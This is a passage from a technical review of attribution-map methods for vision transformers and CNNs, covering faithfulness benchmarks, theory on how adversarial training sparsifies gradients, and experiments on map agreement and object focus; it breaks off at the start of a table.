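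Hesse and colleagues found evidence that keeping the sign of attribution scores improves results. They first fine-tuned the model on images with missing patches, so that such images would not be out of distribution. They then deleted one patch at a time and correlated the drop in the class score with the attribution scores inside the patch. Among the 23 methods they tested, mainly on ResNet-50, signed maps often did better than absolute ones. AttnLRP's pointing score may therefore be higher than 0.83 with signed maps, but the test would have to be rerun to find out by how much.

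Their test is also better suited to comparing an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one. Cumulative removal tests depend on how confident a model is, so two models can get different scores even if their maps are equally faithful. A rank correlation for single patches largely avoids this problem. However, the fine-tuning step could weaken the effects of adversarial training, so researchers would have to check the model's robust accuracy afterwards.

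### Faithfulness on plain vision transformers

Wu and colleagues examined ten methods on ViT-Base, ViT-Large and DeiT. Their measure, SaCo, checks whether pixels with higher scores affect the prediction more. It sorts the pixels by score, divides them into ten equal groups and replaces one group at a time with the image's mean colour. For every pair of groups, it adds the difference in their scores if the higher-scored group caused the larger drop in confidence, and subtracts it otherwise. Dividing this total by the sum of all the differences gives a result between −1 and 1.

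Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and the drops in confidence are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group has the largest drop, so its score differences from the other two groups add 3 and 5. The third group has a larger drop than the second despite its lower score, so their difference subtracts 2. Dividing the total, 6, by the sum of the three differences, 10, gives 0.6. Random scores give a result of zero on average.

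| Method | SaCo on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Chefer and colleagues, 2021 | 0.456 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | 0.390 |
| AttCAT | 0.363 |
| Rollout | 0.245 |
| Raw attention | 0.184 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.165 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.114 |
| Constant weights (Ali and colleagues) | 0.016 |

AttCAT combines gradient times input with attention weights and sums the results over the layers. The three best methods in the table all use both gradients and attention. In an ablation, adding gradients to last-layer attention raised the score from 0.184 to 0.378. Chaining the layers without gradients raised it only to 0.245, and doing both raised it to 0.456.

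The near-zero score for constant attention weights shows that a formula designed for transformers is not necessarily faithful. It also agrees with the results of Achtibat and colleagues, who found that such rules produced noisy maps on images until they changed the rule for linear layers. Wu and colleagues did not test AttnLRP.

SaCo's ranking of the methods depends somewhat on the number of groups. With 20 groups instead of ten, the 2021 rule scored 0.365 and AttCAT 0.362, so the leader's advantage almost disappeared. It also replaces pixels with a uniform colour, so the altered images still differ from the training data.

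Its main advantage over the usual removal tests is that it changes each group separately. Those tests remove the lower-scored pixels only after the higher-scored ones, when the image may already be unrecognisable. In one example from Wu and colleagues, removing the first 30 per cent of the pixels, even in random order, lowered the model's confidence by more than 0.9, so the remaining 70 per cent hardly affected the result. Across their datasets, random maps sometimes beat established methods on the removal tests. Integrated gradients ranked first when the highest-scored pixels were removed first, but last when the order was reversed.

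The replacement for the missing pixels also affects the result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) tested nine replacements on a vision transformer, using 6,000 explanations in total. When pixels were removed, the ranking of the attribution methods depended too much on the replacement to be reliable. Rankings were somewhat steadier when pixels were restored, but they depended on the replacement more than they did for ResNet-50.

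A plain vision transformer can avoid this problem because it can process an image with some patch tokens left out. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, used this approach on three models, including one for X-rays of bones. Random maps did well when patches were restored, since the models recognised many objects from a random selection of patches, but did badly when patches were removed. A good result on only one of these tests is therefore weak evidence that a map is faithful.

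SkipPLUS is a way of combining layers that works with many existing attribution methods. It computes a separate map starting from each layer in the second half of the network and sums the maps, which leaves out the noisy early layers. Mehri and colleagues report that SkipPLUS combined with DecompX, a method from language models, did best on nearly every measure. Even gradient times input was among the better methods once they added SkipPLUS.

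Their comparison also shows how much results can vary between plain vision transformers. On EVA Large, which uses 14-pixel patches, the 2021 rule of Chefer and colleagues performed worse than Grad-CAM. ALTI, another method from language models, did worse than random on ViT-Base when chained by rollout, but was competitive on EVA Large. Multiplying many small numbers had reduced almost all the scores in its chained ViT-Base maps to zero.

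### Shapley values and synthetic images

A region's Shapley value is its average effect on the class score over random selections of other regions. Shapley values provide a reference that does not depend on the object's position. Nishankar and colleagues estimated them for 50 images and compared the resulting ranking of regions with those of five methods, including their own, HiLRP, which extends relevance propagation to windowed, reduced and linear attention.

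| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.06, so Nishankar and colleagues treat HiLRP and Grad-CAM as tied on Swin-T (a small version of Swin) and PVT-v2. HiLRP was clearly better only on EfficientViT-B2. Grad-CAM's strong results on the first two networks count against the idea that it only appears to work because it highlights the centre of the photograph. The test did not include a plain vision transformer, and computing Shapley values also requires running the model on images with missing regions.

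Synthetic images allow a more direct check, because their makers know which features distinguish the classes and can remove them. With FunnyBirds, for example, researchers can delete a beak or a wing without leaving a hole in the picture. These benchmarks still provide little evidence about transformers. Bousselham and colleagues used FunnyBirds to test their own method, LeGrad. Nishankar and colleagues leave FunnyBirds to future work and list CLEVR-XAI, another synthetic benchmark, as covering only convolutional networks.

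### Why authors' own tests look better

Researchers usually evaluate their attribution method with a test that fits its purpose. Achtibat and colleagues designed AttnLRP to divide up the class score and evaluated it by removing pixels. The pointing game uses only the highest point of the map, so AttnLRP can do very well on pixel removal and rank fourth in the pointing game without either result being wrong.

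Some tests match the method even more closely. In DAVE, Wróbel and colleagues average the map over slightly shifted or rotated copies of the image, after undoing each shift or rotation. They illustrate its advantage over AttnLRP and LeGrad with an image rotated by 5 degrees and shifted by a few pixels. This example shows that the averaging works as intended, but not that the maps are more faithful.

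Designers also tend to know their own method better than they know competing ones. Achtibat and colleagues tuned AttnLRP's settings with the same kind of test they later reported, while Nishankar and colleagues used the published version unchanged. Studies may also use different implementations of the same method. Wu and colleagues took their version of Grad-CAM from the 2020 study by Chefer and colleagues, whereas Nishankar and colleagues used a common software library. The difference in code may explain part of the contrast between Grad-CAM's high pointing score and its low SaCo score.

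Independent studies also have weaknesses. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, used absolute values and an uninformative faithfulness test. Tests by a method's own designers do not always favour it. In HiLRP's own pointing-game test on ViT-B/16, it scored 0.70, below AttnLRP and well below Grad-CAM.

### Do transformers need their own formulas?

Grad-CAM, with its formula unchanged, was better at finding the object than AttnLRP and rollout on ViT-B/16. It took 27 milliseconds per image, compared with 57 for AttnLRP.

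An attribution map can highlight the right object and still explain the decision poorly. Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to networks for which it has no complete set of rules. On PVT-v2 and EfficientViT-B2, the input scores summed to zero instead of the class score. The maps still scored 0.80 and 0.93 in the pointing game, so a localisation test would not have revealed the fault.

The evidence on faithfulness for plain vision transformers favors formulas that combine gradients and attention. It comes mainly from one independent study of three similar models, and the advantage did not hold on EVA Large. Rollout and constant attention weights did much worse, so it is more useful to group formulas by how well they track the class score than by the architecture they were made for.

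Santos and colleagues made transformer-specific attribution a condition for extending their work on adversarial training. The benchmarks support a weaker condition, under which researchers can start with Grad-CAM if they also use a gradient-weighted attention method and AttnLRP, keeping the positive and negative signs of AttnLRP's scores. If adversarial training changes the maps from all three methods, the attribution formula is unlikely to be the cause. If only one method's maps change, researchers would need to rule out its formula before concluding that the training caused the change.

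## Theory of how adversarial training changes gradients

Adversarial training rewards correct answers on altered images. Its objective does not include attribution maps, but researchers have found several reasons to expect it to make them sparser, more stable, or more like the object. Some of these arguments apply to any differentiable network, while others apply only to networks with one or two layers or to ReLU networks. A plain vision transformer meets some of their conditions and violates others, mainly because it uses self-attention and layer normalisation.

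### A penalty on the loss gradient

If the pixel values of an image x change by a small δ, the loss L changes by about δ·∇L. An attacker who may change every value by at most ε does best to use the full budget everywhere, raising a value where its derivative is positive and lowering it where the derivative is negative. Each value then adds ε times the size of its derivative, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta)\;\approx\; L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1 .$$

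The last term contains the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. To first order, adversarial training is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on this norm. The idea goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), whose *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes adversarial vulnerability mainly to the linear nature of neural networks. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) derives the formula for attacks measured in any norm. Its penalty has a weight of ε/2 because it averages the losses on the clean and the attacked image. Training on attacked images alone, as Mądry and colleagues do, gives a weight of ε.

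The gradients (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have a Euclidean length of about 1, but their ℓ1 norms are 1 and 1.42. Adversarial training that limits the change to each pixel value separately penalises the ℓ1 norm, so the second gradient gets a 42 per cent larger penalty. Training that limits the Euclidean length of the whole change penalises the gradient's Euclidean length, so the penalty is about the same for both.

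Sparse maps come from the conflict between the penalty and accuracy. The penalty alone is not enough, because halving every entry of a gradient halves the penalty but leaves the Gini index unchanged. Suppose a linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ must satisfy w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1 to separate its classes well. A per-pixel budget favours the weights (1, 0), which drop the weaker feature and have the smallest possible ℓ1 norm, 1. A Euclidean budget favours (0.8, 0.4), which keeps both features and has the smallest ℓ2 norm, but an ℓ1 norm of 1.2.

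The formula requires only a differentiable loss. A vision transformer with GELUs satisfies this at every image, while a ReLU network has kinks where neurons switch on or off. It is less certain how accurate the approximation is at a realistic budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues warn that higher-order terms can dominate, although their experiments suggest that the first-order term usually does. The approximation could fail for a function like (1 + 0.01 sin(1000x))x, an example of the noise that Wróbel and colleagues describe in transformer gradients. Near x = 1 its slope reaches about 11, so the formula predicts an increase of 0.17 for a budget of 4/255, but the largest increase within that budget is about 0.02. If attention makes the gradients of real transformers vary this quickly, the penalty describes their training poorly.

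### From the loss gradient to the map

Attribution maps usually start from a class score, but the penalty acts on the gradient of the loss. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, the two are related by

$$\nabla L = -(1-p)\,(\nabla S_1-\nabla S_2),$$

where class 1 is correct and p is its probability. At an image that the model classifies with 99 per cent confidence, the penalty on the score difference has only a hundredth of its full weight. And if the model adds the same function of the image to both scores, the loss does not change at all, although the map for class 1 does. The argument therefore applies more directly to maps of the difference between two scores. This gap exists for convolutional networks too.

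Another gap is that integrated gradients sums gradients along the whole path from a black image to the photograph, but adversarial training constrains gradients only within a small distance of the training images.

The penalty acts on the input gradient and does not directly constrain attention or propagated relevance, which maps made for transformers use. Suppose the gradient at two pixels is (1, 1) with the attention weights held constant, and changes in those weights contribute (0, −1). The full gradient is then (1, 0), which is sparse and incurs a small penalty. A relevance method that holds the weights constant would still start from (1, 1) and mark both pixels. Adversarial training could also shrink the input gradient without changing the attention matrices, so the theory is compatible with an unchanged rollout map, and a changed one would need further explanation.

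### Sparse weights in one-layer models

The penalty has an exact form in one-layer models, such as logistic regression, which give each input one weight. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, consider losses of the form g(−y w·x), where the label y is 1 or −1 and g is convex and never decreases. The worst attack lowers y w·x by ε‖w‖₁, so the attacked loss is

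$$g\big(\varepsilon\|w\|_1-y\,w\cdot x\big).$$

They then analyse a single training step. After shifting each feature so that its two class averages lie symmetrically around zero, they define its strength as the average of y times the feature. For a group S of features, let $a_S$ be the average strength, weighted by the size of the weights and counted as negative where a weight has the wrong sign. The average growth of the group's weights away from zero is at most

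$$\bar g'\,(a_S-\varepsilon),$$

where $\bar g'$ is the average slope of g. With ε = 0.1, a group with a strength of 0.03 shrinks by at least 0.07 times that slope. For a group with a strength of 0.3, the bound is positive, so its weights may grow.

The theorem assumes that, within each class, the features in the group are independent of those outside it, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent of each other. The group of all pixels meets the condition because it leaves no features out, although the theorem then describes only an average over the whole picture.

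Sparse weights lead directly to sparse maps in these models. For a one-layer model F and a baseline image u, integrated gradients equals

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\big[F(x)-F(u)\big]\,\frac{(x_i-u_i)\,w_i}{\sum_j (x_j-u_j)\,w_j},$$

so a pixel with zero weight gets zero attribution. This step needs a separate weight for each pixel. A vision transformer applies the same patch-reading weights to all 196 patches, so removing one of them would affect the same position in every patch, important or not. Convolutional networks also reuse their filters across the image. Chalasani and colleagues say that their theory covers only one-layer networks, and in their deep convolutional networks a direct penalty on the weights produced much less sparsity than adversarial training did.

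They also prove that, in one-layer models, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty for unstable explanations:

$$L(x)+\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x,x')\big\|_1=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta).$$

Here integrated gradients explains the loss at x with the altered image x′ as baseline. Chalasani and colleagues use this as a proxy for the change between two attribution maps, but justify it only intuitively. Half of their result holds for any differentiable network, including transformers: the left side is never smaller than the right. This follows from completeness, since the attributions sum to the change in the loss and their absolute values sum to at least as much. In a one-layer model, every pixel in the worst attack raises the loss, so no attributions cancel and the two sides are equal. In a transformer, large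 attributions may cancel, so a low adversarial loss does not guarantee stable explanations, although stable explanations still limit the adversarial loss.

### Two-layer networks in the limit

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) prove a sparsity result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They minimise the sum of the ordinary loss, a term for how far an attack can push the model's output in the wrong direction, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. They then let the number of images and hidden neurons go to infinity, while the budget ε and the strength of weight decay go to zero at the same rate.

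In this limit, a subsequence of the trained networks converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss in the class of functions they consider. Where several classifiers achieve that loss, the limit is one that minimises

$$\int \|\nabla f(x)\|_1\,d\mu(x)+\alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B} .$$

The first term averages the ℓ1 norm of the gradient over the data. The second contains the Barron semi-norm, the smallest weight-decay penalty at which a very wide network can represent f. The coefficient α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to budget. For a linear classifier, the expression reduces to ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, a familiar penalty that promotes sparsity. Among equally accurate classifiers, a vanishing budget therefore favors the one with the smallest value of this expression, a preference that is absent when the budget is exactly zero.

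This theorem applies directly to the gradient of the classifier's output, whereas the first-order argument applies to the gradient of the loss. It also predicts two kinds of sparsity: gradients that are zero at many images, and gradients with few nonzero entries at images near the decision boundary.

The limit is far from practical conditions. For example, the theorem allows the number of neurons to equal the number of images n, with both ε and the weight decay set to $n^{-1/3}$. With these choices, $\log^{3/2}(n)/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$, which must go to zero, is still about 5 for a million images. The theorem gives no error bound for a data set of a given size. Its objective is also a variant of standard adversarial training for the cross-entropy loss.

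A transformer does not meet the architectural condition, because the proof represents the limiting classifier as a one-hidden-layer network of infinite width. Lunk and colleagues expect that the result could extend to deep residual networks, for which a comparable theory exists, and to activation functions other than the ReLU. To cover transformers, the proof would have to handle attention and layer normalisation as well as the GELU activation.

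### Robustness and resemblance to the image

Gradients that look to people like features of the object are called perceptually aligned. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain them through a simple identity. Take a linear classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of x·z. The Euclidean distance from x to the decision boundary is

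$$\rho(x)=\frac{|x\cdot z|}{\|z\|}=\|x\|\,|\cos\theta| ,$$

where θ is the angle between the image and z, which is also the gradient. They call the middle expression the alignment. For the image (3, 4), the gradient (3, 4) gives a distance of 5, (1, 0) gives 3, and (4, −3) gives 0. The most robust gradient is a copy of the image.

That conclusion depends on the norm used to limit the attack. If the attack has a separate limit on the change to each input value, the distance is |x·z| divided by the ℓ1 norm of z. For the image (3, 4), the gradient (3, 4) then gives 25/7, or about 3.6, and (0, 1) gives 4. The most robust gradient under this limit is sparse and resembles the image less. Sparsity and resemblance to the image are therefore separate predictions, and a study of transformers should not use one to measure the other. Etmann and colleagues leave other norms to later work. They also note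 that alignment depends on how the image is encoded, including its colour space and normalisation.

For deep networks, they replace the true distance to the boundary with a linear estimate. If c is the predicted class and j the nearest competitor by this estimate, it is

$$\tilde\rho(x)=\frac{S_c(x)-S_j(x)}{\|\nabla S_c(x)-\nabla S_j(x)\|} .$$

In a ReLU network without biases, gradient times input sums to the score, so the estimate again equals an alignment, this time between the image and the gradient of the score difference. Biases add a remainder b, which gives

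$$\tilde\rho(x)\le\frac{|x\cdot g|}{\|g\|}+\frac{|b|}{\|g\|},\qquad g=\nabla(S_c-S_j).$$

The proof covers networks built from linear layers, ReLUs, batch normalisation, pooling and skip connections. The identity fails with layer normalisation because gradient times input sums to almost zero at the layer's input. A classifier that began by applying layer normalisation to the whole image would have an alignment of almost zero for every image, however robust it was. A vision transformer normalises tokens after adding position vectors, so its alignment need not be zero, but it need not equal the robustness either.

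A weaker form of the inequality holds for every differentiable network, including a transformer, if b is defined as the score difference minus x·g. In a ReLU network, b is constant within each region where the network is linear. In a transformer, b can vary with every change to the image and may be large enough to make the bound useless. Researchers could measure b, although finding the nearest competing class takes one gradient per class for every image. If b turned out to be small in robust transformers, more robust models would need better-aligned gradients, at least to the extent that the linear estimate holds. Even in their convolutional network for ImageNet, Etmann and colleagues saw no correlation between robustness and alignment across individual images, though median robustness and median alignment rose together across models.

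### Curvature and steady maps

A small gradient can still change quickly from one image to the next. For a one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), the gradient is H′(w·x)w, and Bhusal and colleagues bound its change by

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\|\le \sup_s|H''(s)|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\| .$$

Halving the weights cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound for integrated gradients has a similar curvature term, which grows with the distance from the baseline, and another term that depends on the slope H′. Adversarial training shrinks the weights of such a model, so both bounds fall.

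In a one-layer model, however, the gradient is a multiple of w for every image, so only its size and possibly its sign can change. Two maps scaled to the same brightness therefore differ at most in sign. The bound doesn't cover the changes in pattern that make real maps unstable.

A more general bound replaces the first two factors with the largest curvature of the network between the two images. It applies to a transformer with GELUs but not to a ReLU network, whose gradient jumps when a neuron switches on or off. However, the adversarial penalty limits slopes without limiting curvature. For example, the function 0.01 sin(100x) never varies by more than 0.02, but its slope changes from 1 to −1 over a distance of about 0.03. Bhusal and colleagues acknowledge that steady predictions do not guarantee a smooth gradient, which fits the decline in output-side stability they measured.

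Attention adds curvature of its own. If a head divides its attention between two patches, doubling the query–key scores doubles the maximum rate at which the attention weights change with the original scores, and quadruples the maximum curvature. The bound would therefore favour transformers with flatter attention, but none of these arguments establishes that adversarial training flattens it.

### Sensitivity to realistic changes

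*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) starts from the premise that photographs occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrays. Small changes along the surface, such as a slight turn of a dog's head, keep the picture realistic, while changes at right angles to it look like noise. A model is off-manifold robust if it reacts much less to changes at right angles to the surface than to changes along it.

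Their first theorem connects off-manifold robustness to the gradient. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4) and only the first direction lies along the surface. The off-manifold part of the gradient makes up 16/25 of its squared length, and the off-manifold part of small random noise causes 16/25 of the average squared change in the output. These two shares are always equal in the limit of small noise, so a model is off-manifold robust exactly when its gradient lies nearly along the surface. The proof uses only a linear approximation, so it also holds for a transformer.

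The second theorem states that if an ideal classifier knows the true probability of every class, its gradient highlights only the parts of the picture that carry information about the class. Srinivas and colleagues call these parts the signal. In pictures of cats and dogs on unrelated backgrounds, the signal is the animal. In a large collection with many classes, the background often carries information too, so even an ideal classifier's gradient may highlight it.

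The link to training is a hypothesis. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a penalty on the gradient's length applies equally in all directions, but the model needs sensitivity only along the data manifold, where it has to tell real images apart. The off-manifold part of the gradient can therefore shrink without reducing accuracy. They show this for linear models and support it with experiments on ResNets, but say they have no rigorous explanation for deep networks. If the argument holds, too strong a penalty would also suppress useful sensitivity, which would lower accuracy and make the gradients look less like the object. A value of ε that is ordinary for a convolutional network might be too large or too small for a transformer, so comparisons at a single ε could mislead.

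The argument depends on architecture at one step, where it assumes that a network can shrink the off-manifold part of its gradient without harming the on-manifold part. Real images do not change abruptly along a grid of patch borders, so the grid pattern in a vision transformer's gradients is largely off-manifold. If the hypothesis holds for transformers, adversarial training should make that grid fade, which would require the model to learn to coordinate the gradients of neighbouring tokens.

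### Do equally robust models have similar maps?

Santos and colleagues expected their findings to extend across architectures partly because of an argument they built on the identity of Etmann and colleagues. Two linear models with similar robustness at x have similar alignments with x. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their gradients, scaled to length 1, and both lie within 90 degrees of the image, then

$$x\cdot(u_1-u_2)\approx 0 .$$

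They then argue that the bracket must be close to zero for this to hold for all x, so the two maps are approximately the same.

The conclusion does not follow from equal robustness at one image. For example, at x = (1, 0, 0), the gradients (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) both have length 1, an alignment of 0.6 and an angle of 53 degrees with x, but they point 106 degrees apart. Saliency maps often use absolute values, which would make these two maps equal. The conclusion still would not follow, because (0.6, 0, 0.8) has the same alignment and marks a different pixel.

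Two gradients can differ in more ways when the image has more pixels. If each has a cosine similarity of 0.1 with a photograph and they are otherwise unrelated, their cosine similarity with each other is about 0.01.

Requiring the equation to hold "for all vectors x" would close this gap for linear models. Their gradients are the same for every x, so enough different images would determine the gradient completely. In a non-linear network, whether convolutional or transformer, every image has its own gradient. Each new image therefore adds one equation but also 150,528 unknown gradient values for each model.

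The argument also implies that equally vulnerable models should have similar maps. Santos and colleagues treat accuracy under attack as a sign of similar robustness, and their two ordinarily trained versions of PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 both had an accuracy of zero. By that standard the two were equally robust and their maps should have matched, but ordinarily trained models generally had only weakly correlated maps. Santos and colleagues leave this difference as an open question and suggest that adversarial training makes models converge on more similar weights.

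The off-manifold account gives a better reason to expect similar maps, because the ideal classifier's gradient depends on the data, not the architecture. A robust transformer and a robust convolutional network would have similar input gradients if both were close to that ideal, but equal robust accuracy alone would not show that they are.

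## Training experiments on convolutional networks

The theoretical arguments predict several changes in attribution maps, but not how large they are in practice. Researchers measure these changes by training the same convolutional network twice, once on ordinary images and once on adversarial ones, and comparing the maps. The results are the baseline for transformers, since an effect can carry over only if it exists in convolutional networks.

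An early report, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), visualised loss gradients. The gradients of adversarially trained networks, unlike those of ordinary networks, followed edges and other features that people notice. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, also tested how networks behaved on altered photographs. They destroyed either the texture, for example by repainting the photographs in another style, or the shape, by shuffling patches, and concluded that adversarially trained networks rely less on texture and more on shape. But *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that the hidden neurons of such networks were not strongly biased towards either and mostly detected low-level features.

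The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) pointed out that claims that attribution maps agree with human perception rested mostly on visualisations. Later studies measured the maps.

### Agreement between models

Santos and colleagues trained three architectures (PreActResNet-18, ResNet-34 and GoogLeNet) in four ways. Two used ordinary training, one with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and the other with Adam, which are both optimisers (algorithms that adjust the weights). The other two used adversarial training, one with ten-step PGD and the other with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single large step. They trained every combination on each of three ten-class image datasets, for a total of 36 models: CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels), STL-10 (96 × 96) and RIVAL10 (224 × 224).

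Adversarial training made the networks more robust. On CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 trained with SGD had an accuracy of 94 per cent on clean images and 0 per cent under an FGSM attack. With PGD training, its accuracy was 83 per cent on clean images and 51 per cent under attack. Accuracy under attack ranged from 34 to 55 per cent across all 18 adversarially trained models, compared with 0 to 23 per cent for the ordinary ones. These figures probably overstate the robustness, since FGSM is weaker than PGD. Santos and colleagues list a perturbation budget of 0.13, which is probably the common 8/255 divided by the standard deviation of the pixel values, about 0.24.

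They then computed six maps per image and model: the input gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, and guided Grad-CAM, which is the product of the previous two. To compare two models, they ranked the pixels in each model's map by score and correlated the two rankings.

The maps of an FGSM-trained model and a PGD-trained model were more similar to each other than the maps of a model trained with SGD and one trained with Adam. Maps from an ordinary and an adversarially trained model correlated only weakly. Two different architectures trained with the same attack also had more similar maps than the same two architectures after ordinary training. This did not hold for Grad-CAM, which scores feature maps instead of pixels.

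The comparison between training methods is slightly uneven. SGD and Adam may reach different weights simply because they are different optimisers, while FGSM and PGD differ mainly in how hard they search for a damaging change. A fairer test would train each kind of model several times with one optimiser and different random seeds. The cross-architecture comparison largely avoids this problem because the training method stays the same within each pair.

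Santos and colleagues also traced where in the network the agreement arises by computing integrated gradients for the outputs of successive blocks. In ordinary models, agreement was low at the first block and became high only at the last, whereas in adversarially trained models it was high from the first block. Adversarial training therefore seems to affect the early layers most.

A separate experiment on a network with six convolutional layers fits this interpretation. Penalising large weights in only the first layer gave 36 per cent accuracy under an FGSM attack, while penalising them in any other single layer gave 11 to 18 per cent. Penalising the input gradient gave 51 per cent. Researchers could look for a similar change in the patch-embedding weights of a vision transformer.

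High agreement does not make the maps correct. Two networks that learned the same shortcut from the same photographs would also have similar maps.

### Attribution on the object

Santos and colleagues drew outlines by hand on 1,200 photographs from STL-10 to test whether the maps agree on the object. They chose 40 images per class at each of three levels of model confidence: below 0.5, 0.5 to 0.9, and above 0.9.

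The ratio of object scores to background scores was higher after PGD training than after ordinary training with Adam for every method except guided backpropagation. In the examples Santos and colleagues examined closely, the main change was lower scores for background pixels. For the input gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, the ratio also rose significantly with confidence in PGD-trained models. The researchers take this as a sign that these three methods can identify models that are right for the right reasons. It could equally mean that large, clear objects produce both high confidence and high ratios.

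Guided backpropagation may be the exception because its maps depend little on what the network has learned. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) cites tests in which these maps stayed the same after researchers randomised the model. But this explanation is incomplete, because the same tests counted against gradient times input and integrated gradients, whose ratios did rise.

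Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) tested object focus more widely in *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* They compared ordinary and PGD-trained versions of five architectures, all trained on ImageNet, under nine attribution methods. They used 2,000 photographs in which the rectangle around the object covered at most half the image. This limit makes it harder to win the pointing game by marking the centre. The table gives the percentage of hits, first for the ordinary network and then for the adversarially trained one. RISE hides random parts of the image and records the change in the class score.

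| Network | Input gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 76.5 → 79.9 | 81.6 → 81.3 | 64.5 → 68.3 | 88.6 → 87.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 76.4 → 85.8 | 83.2 → 86.8 | 92.7 → 90.9 | 93.0 → 92.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 64.5 → 86.2 | 72.3 → 86.7 | 92.0 → 92.0 | 93.2 → 92.1 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 79.1 → 83.3 | 83.1 → 84.6 | 88.4 → 88.0 | 92.1 → 91.0 |
| DenseNet-161 | 66.2 → 86.0 | 76.0 → 87.2 | 88.4 → 88.4 | 92.0 → 92.1 |

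Gradient-based methods improved significantly, most of all on the two networks where the input gradient had performed worst. Grad-CAM and RISE hardly changed. Their scores were already high on most networks, which left little room for improvement, but Grad-CAM gained only four points on AlexNet, where it had plenty of room.

Even gradient-based methods did not improve in every case. The score for integrated gradients on AlexNet fell from 43.9 to 36.7 per cent in a stricter test, which required the rectangle derived from the map to overlap the true one by more than half.

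If adversarial training did not change how well a transformer's Grad-CAM maps locate the object, this would match these results for convolutional networks, so it would not be evidence against the effect carrying over. Comparing input gradients would be more informative.

Nourelahi and colleagues also tested two ResNet-50 models trained with AdvProp, which mixes ordinary and adversarial images. In the pointing game, these models' input gradients scored 73.2 and 75.6, compared with 64.5 for the ordinary model and 86.2 for the PGD-trained model. But the AdvProp models had the highest reported accuracy on adversarial images, at 74 and 69 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for the PGD-trained ResNet-50. If those accuracies are comparable, robust accuracy alone does not predict how well a network's gradients locate the object.

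### Reliance on the background

A map may fall on the object while the network still depends on the background. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, tested this dependence without attribution maps. They added random noise either to the object or to everything around it, using the object outlines in RIVAL10, a data set they had created. With $a_{\mathrm{fg}}$ for the accuracy under noise on the object, $a_{\mathrm{bg}}$ for the accuracy under noise on the background, and $\bar a$ for the mean of the two, they define relative foreground sensitivity as

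$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{\mathrm{bg}}-a_{\mathrm{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)} .$$

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that mean accuracy, which makes the measure comparable across networks that tolerate noise to different degrees. If a network has an accuracy of 0.9 under background noise and 0.7 under object noise, the gap is 0.2 out of a possible 0.4, so the measure is 0.5.

Most networks were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background. But adversarially trained ResNets had a significantly lower relative foreground sensitivity than ordinary ones, so they seem to use the background more. This appears to contradict Santos and colleagues' findings from hand-drawn outlines.

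Santos and colleagues reply that the experimental conditions were quite different, and that Moayeri and colleagues gave no uncertainty estimates for the main comparison and appear to have tested fewer parameter values for the adversarially trained ResNets. The point about uncertainty has some force, because the trials do not show how much the measure varies from one training run to the next. Chance in the noise can hardly explain the result, however, since each type of model was tested on about 350,000 noisy images.

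Both findings could also be true. The input gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the pixels, whereas the noise had a standard deviation of 30 to 210 on the scale of 255, far beyond the perturbation sizes usually used in adversarial training. A network may respond to small changes mainly on the object and still lose accuracy when heavy noise covers the surroundings. The models also differed. Moayeri and colleagues froze networks already trained on ImageNet and fitted only a new final layer, while Santos and colleagues trained theirs on ten classes. Running both tests on the same models would settle much of the dispute. RIVAL10 would suit this because it includes an outline of every object.

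### Sparsity and two kinds of stability

Bhusal and colleagues measured how sparse and how stable the maps are. They trained a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They averaged each measure over 1,000 test images that all versions of a network classified correctly. The table shows the values before and after adversarial training. A higher Gini index means a sparser map, and a lower relative output stability (ROS) means a more stable one.

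| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
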